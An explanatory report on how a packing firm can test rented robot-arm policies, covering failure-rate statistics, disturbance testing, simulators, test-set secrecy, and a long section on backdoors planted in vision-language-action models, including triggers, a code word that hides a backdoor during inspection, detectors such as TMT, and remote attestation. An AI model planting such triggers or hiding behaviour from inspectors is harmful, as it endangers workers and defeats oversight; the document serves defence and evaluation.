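If one of the 59 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5 per cent to 7.8 per cent. With two failures it is 10.3 per cent. In a test of 299 trials, one failure raises the bound from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to 2.1 per cent, which would mean about 250 spoiled orders a day.

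A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails once in 200 orders fails half as often as the 1 per cent limit allows, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even one that fails once in 1,000 orders would be rejected about a quarter of the time. The firm can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows one or two failures.

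The firm has to choose its test plan before it starts. Suppose it plans 59 clean trials, sees one failure, extends the test to 93, sees another and extends it to 124. Each number is correct for a test planned that way from the beginning. But using them one after another gives a policy three attempts to pass, which raises the chance of accepting one with a 5 per cent failure rate from 5 per cent to 9 per cent. GS and colleagues recommend adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible, which creates the same problem because they give no correction for the repeated looks.

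### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the firm check the results after every trial without raising the error rate. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The firm names a failure rate it would be happy with, say 0.1 per cent, and one it refuses to accept, say 1 per cent. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

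- each success adds ln(0.99/0.999), which is −0.00905;
- each failure adds ln(0.01/0.001), which is 2.303.

If the firm wants at most about a 5 per cent chance of either mistake, it accepts the policy when the score falls to −2.944 and rejects it when the score reaches 2.944. It therefore accepts the policy after 326 trials without a failure. One failure before then delays acceptance to trial 581, and the firm rejects the policy if two failures occur within the first 185 trials.

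A fixed plan with the same protection needs 628 trials. The sequential test needs about 415 on average for a policy that fails once in 1,000 orders, which saves the firm more than ten hours. A bad policy usually fails the test sooner. The test would reject a policy that spoils one order in 20 after about 40 trials.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot policies, notes that other sequential tests remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The firm must still choose one before the first trial. It can also end a fixed plan early once the outcome is certain, for example after the third failure if the plan allows two.

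### CORE-RL's tests under disturbance

GS and colleagues test a policy first under normal conditions, then while disturbing what the policy observes and how the robot carries out its commands. Both disturbances happen outside the policy, so the tester needs no help from the vendor. The packing firm could do the same from its own computers by darkening the camera images, delaying replies by a tenth of a second or slightly altering the joint targets.

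The researchers arrange the disturbances in a grid. One grid combines sensor noise of 0, 5 or 10 per cent of the full range with action noise of the same sizes, giving nine settings. At each setting they compute the Clopper-Pearson bound and issue a certificate if the bound is 5 per cent or lower. The settings that pass form the policy's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the renter has evidence for using the policy.

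Testing nine settings gives more chances of a wrong result than testing one, so the permitted error is divided among them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent at all nine settings, the packing firm would need 517 trials without a failure at each, or 4,653 in total. These would take 233 hours on one station, compared with 15 hours if the firm tested only one setting.

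GS and colleagues worked in simulation, where they could run 10,000 trials per setting. They trained 12 small policies, one for each combination of three tasks and four training methods, and then treated them as black boxes. Two of the training methods penalised unsafe behaviour. At an overall confidence of 90 per cent, only two of the 12 policies passed under normal conditions. These are five of the results:

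| Task | Training method | Failed the task | Broke the safety limit | Either | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Four-legged walker | TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | Pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | Fail |
| Car | TRPO with safety penalty | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | Fail |
| Point robot | TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | Pass |

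PPO and TRPO are standard methods of training by trial and error. A renter who looked only at completed tasks would have approved the first walker, which broke its safety limit in almost every trial.

Sensor noise caused far more failures than action noise. The point robot that passed failed about 3 per cent of the time with 10 per cent action noise, but 39 per cent of the time with 5 per cent sensor noise and no action noise. If robot arms behave similarly, testing with a smudged lens is more important than testing with a slightly loose joint, though the policies in this experiment received numerical readings rather than camera images.

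Results close to the limit depend partly on luck, even with 10,000 trials. Under normal conditions, the car policy with the safety penalty failed 4.60 per cent of the time. Its bound was 5.10 per cent, which is above the limit, so it did not get the certificate. With 5 per cent action noise, it failed 4.44 per cent of the time and passed with a bound of 4.93 per cent. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it isn't good evidence that the car drives better with noise.

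Whether a policy passes can also depend on the safety budget. For the point robot under small bounded disturbances, the bound averaged 3.3 per cent with a budget of 100 but 47.5 per cent with a budget of 25. The renter, not the vendor, should therefore set the budget, based on what could hurt someone in the renter's building.

CORE-RL's other certificate, a guaranteed minimum for the average reward, was less useful. The point robot's average reward was about 22, but the guaranteed minimum was −278 because the method allows for a very wide range of possible rewards. A packing firm would learn more from counting failures. The researchers have not tried the method on a physical system, and they trained each of the 12 policies only once.

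### Checking rules that unfold over time

Some requirements concern the order and timing of events, which a measurement at a single moment can't capture. An arm may pass close to a worker, for instance, but it must not linger there. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, check such requirements using only recordings of the robot's behaviour. They write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time. One of their rules for a small wheeled robot reads:

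always (distance < 0.5 m → within 50 steps, distance ≥ 0.5 m)

Whenever the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle, it must move away again within 50 time steps. A program scores each recording. The score is positive if the robot kept this rule and negative if it broke it, and the size shows by how much.

The packing firm could require the gripper to stay closed until the mug is less than three centimetres above the bottom of the box. Opening at two centimetres would score +1 and opening at five would score −2. The firm can therefore learn from every trial, including successes that were nearly failures. If the scores of successful trials drift towards zero during the test, the gripper may be wearing out or the policy may be performing poorly with certain goods.

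For each rule, Sakano and colleagues report the average score over all runs, the worst score from a single run, and the average score over the runs that broke the rule. A worst score far below those of the other violations points to a rare but severe failure that someone should investigate.

The researchers tried this in a racing game, Mario Kart, and in a simulation of the wheeled robot. In the game, the car kept the rule about staying on the track in 8 per cent of runs. After they increased the penalty for leaving the track and retrained the policy, it kept the rule in 99 per cent. The worst run scored −19 both times, so a renter who looked only at the percentage would miss that the worst case had not improved.

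In simulation, retraining raised the wheeled robot's compliance with a rule against long, sharp turns from 9 to 36 per cent. The abstract reports a 27 per cent improvement for the physical robot, but that figure matches the gain in simulation. The paper describes only a smoother path for the physical robot.

The renter of a hosted policy can run the same checks but can't retrain the policy. The renter can still send the vendor the recordings and the rules the policy broke, which are more useful than a complaint that the arms seem clumsy. The scores also don't bound the failure rate, and Sakano and colleagues don't address which situations to test. The packing firm can partly make up for this by counting every broken rule as a failure in the Clopper-Pearson calculation.

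### Simulators, world models and automatic judges

Each trial takes three minutes, so the firm will look for a test that takes fewer resources than real arms and human inspectors. Wan and colleagues compare checking methods by the resources they need, how early and how often they produce results, and how much can be learned about the task from a good score. Across the methods they surveyed, results that took fewer resources to produce were generally less trustworthy.

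A simulator records exactly where every object is, so a short program can check whether a mug is in a box. The simplest programs check only the mug's final position, so they would count the task as complete even if the arm threw the mug in. Some benchmarks check safety separately, and Wan and colleagues found that, across these benchmarks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Good results in a simulator may also depend on tidy scenes. *XPolicyLab* reports results from August 2026 on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The leading policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 77.8 per cent of trials in clean scenes but only 1.9 per cent in randomised ones. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, fell from 70.7 to 46.0 per cent. Someone comparing only the clean scores would have chosen FastWAM, even though it did far worse than π0.5 in randomised scenes.

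The same project ran policies on physical robots, with ten trials on each of 18 tasks. π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8 per cent, although it ranked fifth in the matching simulation. The policy that ranked first in simulation was not in the physical top ten. The tasks were deliberately varied, so these results don't predict how well a policy tuned to one packing job would do. Ten trials are also too few to judge performance on any single task with much precision. Even ten successes out of ten would only support the claim that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

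A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, often as video. It can generate a video of the arm carrying out the policy's commands, so nobody needs to program a simulator. But the video may show the mug landing in the box when the real mug would have slipped. A person or another model also has to judge the video.

Wan and colleagues describe a test called GE-Sim 2.0, which used one automatic judge on both generated and recorded videos of the same tasks. The judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two, which the GE-Sim team attributed to flaws in the generated videos. WorldEval and WorldGym also use models to judge generated videos, but Wan and colleagues found no measurement of how often those models misjudge them.

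Automatic judges make mistakes on real video too. In one study in the survey, leading models that understand images classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. The packing firm could use its planner as the judge, since it already checks the cameras to see whether an order is finished. But if the planner misses one failure in five and approves all 299 trials, the upper bound on the true failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent, or 150 spoiled orders a day.

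Wrongly failing a good order is as troublesome as passing a bad one. If the planner wrongly failed one good order in 100, it would flag about three of 299 perfect trials. Under a rule that allows no failures, the firm would then reject a perfect policy 95 per cent of the time. The firm should have a person review every order the planner flags and a random sample of those it approves, and use the sample to estimate how many failures the planner misses.

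Some policies also report their own confidence. Wan and colleagues place such signals among the easiest to obtain, but a policy can report high confidence even when it fails. In acceptance testing, a vendor's confidence score therefore can't replace checking whether the robot completed the task.

Simulation is still useful for rejecting weak candidates early and for finding conditions worth testing on the real robot. Wan and colleagues also describe SureSim, which runs a few trials both on the robot and in simulation, measures the average difference between the two sets of results, and corrects a larger set of simulated results by that amount. The correction applies to only one policy, so the firm would have to measure it again if the vendor retrained the model.

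### When the calculation misleads

The formulas assume that every trial is independent. GS and colleagues ensure this by starting each simulated trial with new random conditions. In a packing hall, 30 trials in a row may share the same light, roll of tape and slightly loose camera. If they do, 30 successes on a cloudy morning provide an amount of evidence closer to that from a few independent trials than from 30.

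Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in a session and r is the correlation between their results. If the firm runs 300 trials in ten sessions of 30 and the correlation is 0.1, it has the equivalent of about 77 independent trials. With no failures, the bound is then about 3.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The firm would do better to spread the trials over many days and all 20 stations, shuffle the orders, and reset any memory that the policy keeps between trials.

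Testing on a random mix of orders can miss a weakness in how the policy handles one kind of order. If fragile goods make up 5 per cent of orders, a test of 299 contains about 15 fragile ones. Fifteen trials without a failure support only the claim that the policy fails on fewer than 18 per cent of fragile orders. If the firm cares about fragile goods, it needs a separate set of trials for them. Random trials are also unlikely to include a trigger that someone has deliberately hidden in the policy.

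Conditions change after the test as well. Suppose a policy fails on less than 1 per cent of orders in a sound test in March that includes no gift boxes. In November, a line of shiny gift boxes makes up a tenth of the firm's orders. If the arms fail on one gift box in five, those failures alone spoil 240 orders a day, twice as many as a 1 per cent failure rate across all orders would.

The firm can write the ranges it has tested into the planner's instructions, so that orders outside them go to a person. It should run new trials before it adds a product line, moves a camera or replaces the lamps, and whenever the vendor updates the policy.

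### Who should hold the test set

A vendor that knows the test can train for it. If it learns that the firm will test the policy by packing 40 particular products, it can collect recordings of those 40 and neglect the rest of the catalogue. An engineer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a known test has the same effect, even without intending to cheat. Wan and colleagues propose a way to detect this when a vendor trains a policy against an automatic judge, which is to score the results again with judges not used in training and see whether the improvement remains.

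The renter should hold the test set or pay an independent tester to hold it. The renter can tell the vendor the task, the conditions, the definition of failure and the pass mark, which the vendor needs to build a suitable policy, but should withhold the specific orders and layouts used in the test. The renter must also exclude those orders and layouts from the recordings it uploads for fine-tuning, or the vendor will unknowingly train on the test.

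The test is hard to keep secret when the policy is hosted, because every camera image goes to the vendor's server. After one run, the vendor could have a picture of every order. The firm should therefore draw unused trials for the next test from a much larger private list. It can also run the test through its ordinary account during working hours, which makes it harder for the vendor to recognise test requests and answer them with a better model.

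Repeated attempts make an unreliable policy more likely to pass, even if no details of the test leak. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions, each failing 1 per cent of the time, to a test of 299 trials with no failures allowed. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The firm should limit the number of attempts in the contract or demand more trials each time.

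Vendors can fairly object to secret tests, since a customer who wants to escape a contract could invent impossible orders afterwards. To prevent this, before the test begins, the firm can give the vendor a hash of the full trial list combined with a long random number, which keeps anyone from guessing the contents. When the firm later reveals the list and the number, the vendor can recompute the hash to confirm that the list hasn't changed.

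A person with one robot arm can manage 59 trials over a weekend but probably not 2,995. Shared testing centres could help. RoboChallenge, for example, runs submitted policies on a fleet of real robots and scores them. Its tasks may differ from the renter's, so a good score justifies starting one's own trials but doesn't replace them. If the vendor pays for the testing, the renter should ask whether the vendor saw the tasks beforehand, how many versions it submitted and whether the centre published every result.

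## Hidden triggers that acceptance tests miss

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. In the poisoned-recordings example, a yellow sticker on a box triggered the arm to let go too early. The packing firm could run thousands of orders without that sticker and see nothing wrong.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in two ways. Someone who supplies training recordings can tamper with a few of them before the vendor trains the policy as usual, an attack known as data poisoning. Someone who controls the training, such as a dishonest vendor or one of its employees, can change the training procedure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks on robot policies, lists four kinds of trigger: words in the instruction, pixel patterns, physical objects and robot positions. When the trigger appears, the policy may fail at random, pursue a goal the attacker chose, or gradually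 drift off course.

Researchers planted all the backdoors described below themselves. None of their papers reports finding one in a commercial policy.

### Why ordinary trials miss the trigger

Let q be the share of orders in which the trigger appears, f₁ the failure rate when it does, and f₀ the failure rate when it doesn't. The overall failure rate is

p = q f₁ + (1 − q) f₀

Suppose the policy always fails when the trigger is present, and that the trigger occurs by chance in one order in a million. The probability that none of 2,995 trials contains the trigger is (1 − 0.000001)²⁹⁹⁵, or 99.7 per cent. If every trial succeeds, the firm concludes with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails on less than 0.1 per cent of orders. The backdoor doesn't make this conclusion wrong, because it adds only one failure per million orders, or about one every 83 days in the packing hall.

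But the bound holds only for the conditions in the test, and an attacker can change q. An attacker who put the sticker on one box in a hundred would spoil 120 orders a day, ten times the limit the firm thought it had established. Using a single sticker while a worker was reaching under the gripper could cause an injury and would barely change the failure rate.

The firm could search for the trigger. If it sells 4,000 products, it could run one three-minute trial with each in view, which would take 200 hours on one station. This would probably expose a backdoor triggered by a single one of those products. If the trigger is a product combined with one of 200 possible instructions, there are 800,000 combinations and the search would take 40,000 hours. The trigger may also be an object that the firm doesn't sell.

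### Attacks in simulation

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on OpenVLA, a published seven-billion-parameter model, by an attacker who controls its training. The backdoor makes the policy fail without steering it toward a particular wrong action. The arm starts normally, then strays further and further from its path.

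With a red mug as the trigger, the attacked policies completed 95 to 100 per cent of tasks when the mug was absent and at most 5 per cent when it was present. The original model completed at least 93 per cent with the mug in view, so the mug alone didn't cause the failures.

The backdoor also remained after further training. After the researchers fine-tuned the attacked policies on different sets of tasks, the attack still scored between 71 and 100 per cent on their measure, which combines normal performance with failure under the trigger. If a vendor fine-tunes a base model on a renter's clean recordings, the fine-tuning may therefore not remove a backdoor already in the base model.

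Other attacks make the robot do something specific that the attacker has chosen. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GoBA, which uses physical objects in the training data as triggers. When the object appears, the arm carries out the attacker's goal instead of its instruction. *DropVLA* (Xu, 2025) attached a trigger to a single action, such as opening the gripper.

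*TMT* (2026), a paper about detecting backdoors, reproduces all three attacks on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks:

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Tasks completed without the trigger | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Task fails | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| GoBA | Arm pursues another goal | 95.0% | 0.4% |
| DropVLA | Gripper opens | 94.0% | 0.0% |

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks many attacks on the same three models. It also adds BackdoorVLA, an attack meant to make the arm carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, which is harder than making it fail. In simulation, the arm did so in 58.4 per cent of triggered runs on average, but in only about 28 per cent on LIBERO-10.

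Li and colleagues point out that counting any failed task as a successful attack inflates the score, because a weak policy often fails without being attacked. BackdoorVLA's stricter measure avoids this.

Two further attacks exploit the way robot policies produce movements. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues) targets policies such as π0 that generate smooth, continuous actions, because earlier attacks didn't transfer to them directly. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues) relies on a robot following an action chunk without looking again. If each action is a change from the previous position, small errors add up over the chunk. A policy that returns absolute target positions, as π0.7 does, should be less exposed to this.

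### How many recordings an attacker needs

The packing firm's imagined attacker altered 50 of 10,000 recordings, or 0.5 per cent. According to Failure First's third-party summary of the *DropVLA* paper, altering 0.31 per cent was enough for an attack that succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. For the packing firm, that would be 31 recordings.

Other experiments needed more poisoned data. When Li and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the training data from 4 to 2 per cent, BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA fell from 75 to 61 per cent. Another team tried SilentDrift and TabVLA (DropVLA's original name) on a smaller model with 2 per cent of the recordings poisoned. Neither attack worked reliably, and SilentDrift had no measurable effect.

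The number of recordings an attacker must tamper with depends on the model, the task and the attack. A renter can't assume that a few bad recordings among thousands of good ones are harmless, though a contractor who tampers with 50 may still fail.

### Attacks on physical robots

Li and colleagues also ran 200-trial tests on a seven-joint Franka arm controlled by a version of π0. TabVLA made the arm release its gripper in 20 per cent of triggered trials, compared with 94 per cent in simulation on the same model with a visual trigger. BackdoorVLA produced the attacker's movements 50 per cent of the time, about the same as in simulation.

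However, the policy with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 60 per cent of its ordinary tasks, so it would have failed the packing firm's acceptance test within a few trials. The experiment shows that a targeted backdoor can work through real cameras and motors, but not that it can do so in a policy good enough to pass the test.

*TMT* describes planting GoBA in π0.5 on another physical arm. When asked to put a carrot in a pot while an eggplant was nearby, the arm picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the table. The paper gives detection rates for this arm but no success rate for the attack.

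### Backdoors that an instruction can switch off

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes backdoors that a second hidden signal can suppress. One code word in the instruction helps activate the harmful behaviour, and another cancels it even while the other triggers remain. One version combines the activating word with an altered reading of the arm's joints, and a second also requires a pattern in the camera image.

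They poisoned 20 per cent of the recordings used to train SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters, and tested it on 100 frames (recorded moments) kept out of the training. The full trigger produced the harmful action on 63 to 71 per cent of frames, but the action never appeared with the suppressing word. In the version with three triggers, no single trigger or pair had any effect, so a tester who had found two of the three would still see normal behaviour.

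The policy receives the joint reading at every step, whatever position the arm is really in. An attacker therefore needs control over the data sent to the model. A dishonest host has that control, but an outsider who can only leave objects on the table does not. The host could also add the suppressing word to every request during an inspection.

The researchers then tried to detect the attack with an isolation forest, a method that flags actions unlike those the policy normally predicts. It flagged 96 to 98 per cent of triggered inputs for an earlier attack called State Backdoor, but only 1 to 18 per cent for the two suppressible attacks. Because the attacks differ in other ways, the gap doesn't measure the effect of adding a suppressing word. The detector's settings allow it to flag about 10 per cent of ordinary inputs, so its results on the suppressible attacks are little better than chance.

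Two other detectors still caught both attacks:

- The repetition check sends each triggered input twice and counts how often the harmful action returns the second time. It returned in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, well above the alarm level of 30 per cent.
- The distribution check compares the policy's actions on 100 triggered frames with its actions on clean ones. It scored at least 100, against an alarm level of 1.

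Both checks require knowing the trigger, and the repetition check also requires a description of the harmful action. A renter can therefore use them to confirm a suspected backdoor, but not to find an unknown one.

The attacks succeeded less often on OpenVLA with LIBERO data, at rates between 24 and 50 per cent. The distribution check missed them there, but the repetition check caught them on three of the four task sets. Syeda and Elmahallawy also filmed a physical arm, but they scripted its movements to illustrate the idea. They have not yet run a poisoned policy on a robot, and results on single frames can't show whether the arm would recover once it received its next camera image.

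### What the undetectability theorem proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir asked whether better testing could ever solve this problem. They considered a buyer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They proved one result about testing the model from the outside and another about inspecting its internals.

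The result about testing assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that most of the internet already relies on. The company starts with an honest classifier h and adds a hidden check. The altered classifier h̃ reads part of each input x as a message m and a signature s:

h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if Verify(public key, m, s) = valid

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature in any practical amount of time. A tester without the key therefore can't find an input on which h and h̃ give different answers, although such inputs exist. For every efficient test D that uses only inputs and outputs,

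|Pr(D accepts h) − Pr(D accepts h̃)| ≤ ε(n)

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. The company can do this to any classifier. Even someone who records a triggered input can't use it to make a new one.

Someone who could read the model's code might notice the signature check. The result about inspection shows that a trigger can be hidden even from that reader, but only for particular training methods. One is random Fourier features, a simple technique that passes the data through randomly chosen waves before fitting a model. The company secretly changes how it draws the random numbers that determine the waves. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is related to the mathematics behind some modern encryption, is too hard to solve. Under that assumption, no efficient inspector can tell the altered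 model from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data.

The theorem shows only that a skilled attacker can build some backdoors that nobody can detect. An employee who tampers with recordings has no control over signatures or random numbers, and the resulting backdoor may leave obvious traces. In OpenVLA, for example, the BadVLA attack reduced the similarity between the model's internal values for a scene with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means the same direction.

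The inspection result also doesn't cover vision-language-action models, which are far more complicated than the models in the proof. The signature has to reach the policy unchanged, which is difficult through a camera because light and image compression alter the pixels. A written instruction would carry it more easily. Finally, the theorem is about finding a backdoor before anyone uses it. Once the trigger appears, the arm behaves differently, and a monitor may notice.

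The testing result means that if the vendor itself may be malicious, the packing firm cannot prove the policy has no backdoor, however many trials it runs through the API.

### Defences by access

Detecting or removing a backdoor gets easier with more access to the policy, as this table shows.

| Access | What a defender can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Change the inputs, repeat requests, watch the robot for unusual movements | The renter |
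| Internal activations while the policy runs | Look for unusual patterns inside the model | The vendor, or a renter with downloadable weights |
| Weights and the means to retrain | Remove a backdoor once its trigger is known | The vendor, or a renter with downloadable weights |
| Training recordings and code | Look for tampered recordings or hidden checks | The vendor and any auditor it admits |

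A renter of a hosted policy or a sealed program has only the first kind of access, but the most successful detector tested so far on robot policies needs the second.

### How TMT detects a trigger

TMT monitors a policy while it runs and raises an alarm when the model's internal activity looks unusual, even if the trigger is unknown. A VLA converts its images and instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers, then passes the tokens through a series of layers that each modify them. TMT checks both the tokens and the changes each layer makes.

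1. The defender runs the policy on tasks without a trigger and records its internal values. The policy itself doesn't change.
2. A small network f learns what ordinary tokens look like. During training it receives a mixture of real tokens X and random noise ε, and has to predict ε − X. When there is no noise in the mixture, its best guess for familiar tokens is −X, so adding X to the guess should give almost zero. The first score is therefore ‖X + f(X)‖² / (Nd), where N is the number of tokens and d the length of each. The network also receives an average of the previous request's tokens as context.
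3. A second network learns how each layer normally changes the tokens. The second score is the error in its prediction, averaged over the tokens with the largest errors.
4. TMT then has to choose which layer to watch. It waits until the first score flags a suspicious run on a familiar task and the layers also behave unusually. It picks the layer whose behaviour differs most from normal.
5. The defender sets an alarm level for each score using ordinary runs that played no part in the training. During operation, TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its level.

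The researchers trained TMT on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the others. They also tried an easier version in which TMT's training included ordinary runs of every task. A false alarm here means an ordinary run with at least one alarm.

| Attack | Caught on new tasks | False alarms on new tasks | Caught on familiar tasks | False alarms on familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 1.6% |
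| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.25% |

At GoBA's false alarm rate on new tasks, the packing hall would interrupt more than 1,000 good orders a day, compared with 72 at the rate for familiar tasks. The detector also has to react quickly. On new tasks, TMT took an average of 5.68 requests to detect DropVLA in the runs where it raised an alarm. At two requests a second, that is almost three seconds, and the robot may already have dropped the mug by then.

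The results on new tasks also depend on the earlier incident in step 4. Until an incident occurs, TMT has only its first score, which on new tasks detected every BadVLA run but just 0.57 per cent of GoBA runs and 15.2 per cent of DropVLA runs. So the first attack may succeed before TMT is fully working.

On the physical arm, TMT caught every GoBA run and raised no false alarms on two new tasks, with 30 runs per task. Even 60 ordinary runs without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 5 per cent, or 600 interruptions a day in the packing hall.

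TrustVLA, another detector that reads a policy's internal values, measures how uncertain the model is at each token and layer. In the same simulated comparison on new tasks, it performed as well as TMT against BadVLA but caught only 18 per cent of GoBA runs and raised false alarms on 51 per cent of ordinary ones. The comparison comes from the TMT paper, which describes it as post hoc, so TrustVLA deserves an independent trial. The paper also reports no tests of TMT against suppressible backdoors or backdoors designed to evade it.

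### Removing a known backdoor

*TMT* also describes a way to clean a policy by retraining it. The researchers set up two copies of each simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The attacked policy chooses its actions from the clean scene, where it still behaves well, and the arm performs the same actions in both. A copy of the policy then learns to choose those actions with or without the trigger.

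After this retraining, success with the trigger rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 per cent for all three attacks, while success without it fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The method works much better than the ordinary fine-tuning that failed to remove BadVLA, but the defender must know the trigger and be able to change the weights.

If the packing firm discovered that the yellow sticker was a trigger, it could ask the vendor for a repair. It would then test the new version with and without the sticker and repeat its ordinary acceptance test, because retraining may also have changed how the arm handles other goods. The firm still couldn't rule out a second backdoor with a different trigger.

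### A detector run by the vendor

The simplest way around the renter's lack of access is for the vendor to run the detector on its own servers. Any reply could include an alarm along with the 50 actions, and the station would stop when it received an alarm. The first TMT score takes about three milliseconds to compute, so it would add little delay.

This would help against a poisoned dataset or base model, where the vendor is also a victim, but not against a malicious vendor, which could falsely report that there is no problem. A malicious host doesn't need a backdoor in the weights, because it can send a harmful reply at any time.

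The firm should ask which version of the policy the detector was fitted to, what share of ordinary runs it flags, and whether the fitting data included the firm's own tasks. The vendor can refit the detector on the firm's acceptance trials. But if those trials happen to include the trigger, the detector may learn to treat it as normal.

### An outside auditor

An auditor working for the renter can examine what the vendor won't show customers. With only the policy's activations, the auditor can run a detector like TMT and check the vendor's claims about that detector. With the weights, the auditor can also search for inputs that produce unusual behaviour, though the search may not find the trigger.

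Access to the training recordings may help an auditor most. If 50 of the contractor's 10,000 recordings are bad, a random sample of 500 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. Watching all 500 takes a little over eight hours at a minute each. The auditor still has to recognise that the arm is letting go at the wrong moment, which may be hard in a recording designed to look competent.

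Sampling works less well further up the supply chain, where the base model may have learned from millions of recordings and pictures. An auditor could review a few thousand and easily miss all the bad ones. A malicious vendor could also hand over clean recordings that it never used for training. Records and hashes from the training run would expose some substitutions, but only if a system outside the vendor's control produced them.

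An audit also covers only one version of the policy. The firm needs evidence that this version is answering its requests, and it needs a new audit after any significant update. Vendors may resist audits because an auditor with access to the weights could leak them. Running the audit inside a trusted execution environment could reduce that risk.

### What the renter can change alone

The packing firm can also try to spoil the trigger by altering its requests. Li and colleagues tested several such changes against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA in simulation. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time.

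| Change to the request | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to the images | 75.6% |
| Random changes to the instruction | 75.6% |
| A language model screens instructions for triggers | 54.7% |
| A protective sentence before the instruction | 0% |

The protective sentence also stopped the arm from completing any ordinary task. In *BadVLA*, neither image compression nor added noise did much to stop the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that random noise can neutralise some backdoors, but only those whose trigger is a small change to the input, and a mug or a popcorn container is much too large a change.

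STRIP, an older method from image recognition, changes each input several times and measures how much the outputs vary. A trigger may dominate the model's response, so that the outputs vary unusually little. A renter can run STRIP through an API, but it needs many requests for each observation. In the *TMT* comparison on new tasks, STRIP caught 23 per cent of BadVLA runs and less than 5 per cent of the others. The researchers left it out of their physical tests because it was too slow for the robot.

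The firm has more control over the words it sends. Its planner could choose from a list of 200 approved sentences, and the client could block anything else. This would prevent an outsider from passing a code word through the planner in an order note. Word triggers can be effective. Li and colleagues found that words alone activated BackdoorVLA in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 46 per cent for objects alone. The acceptance test should include all 200 sentences, because a trigger can be an ordinary word, such as "carefully", which TabVLA used.

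Images are harder to restrict. The firm can black out everything beyond the packing table before sending a picture, but the goods and boxes have to stay visible. BadVLA still had some effect when its trigger patch covered 1 per cent of the image, and the patch's position hardly mattered.

The renter can also watch for strange movements without seeing inside the policy. RND, one of the detectors in the *TMT* comparison, used only readings of the robot's state. It learns which are normal and flags unfamiliar ones. It caught 99 per cent of BadVLA runs, 86 per cent of GoBA runs and 60 per cent of DropVLA runs on familiar simulated tasks, but was almost useless on new ones. It matched TMT's perfect score on the physical arm.

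The packing arms do the same job all day, so the results for familiar tasks are more relevant. On those tasks, RND needed an average of 11 to 26 requests to raise an alarm, or roughly 5 to 13 seconds at the arms' pace. It also flagged 3 to 5 per cent of ordinary runs, which would mean at least 400 false alarms a day across the hall. The firm could use RND to stop an arm that has been misbehaving for several seconds, but it would be too slow to prevent a dropped mug. A safety filter might not prevent the drop either, because opening the gripper can be within every speed and force limit.

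## Remote attestation: proving which policy is running

Acceptance tests, detectors and audits all examine one version of the policy, but a vendor can save money by quietly switching to a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for rented language models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and judged trusted hardware the most robust defence against a provider that tries to hide the swap.

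Remote attestation usually relies on hardware to sign evidence of which software a machine is running. The firm then has to connect that evidence to a test result.

### The exchange, message by message

Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, describe the usual form of the protocol as a challenge and a response. Between a packing station and the vendor's server, it would run like this:

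1. A checking program in the packing hall picks a long random number n, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. A protected part of the server retrieves the measurement m, which is a hash of the software that the server loaded.
3. The server's hardware signs both numbers with a private key k that never leaves the chip, giving s = Sign(k, m, n). The server returns m, n and s, along with a certificate in which the chip maker vouches for the key.
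4. The checking program verifies the certificate and the signature, and confirms that n is the number it just sent. It then compares m with the reference value, which is the known-good hash.
5. If everything matches, the station starts sending camera images to the server. Otherwise the arms stay still.

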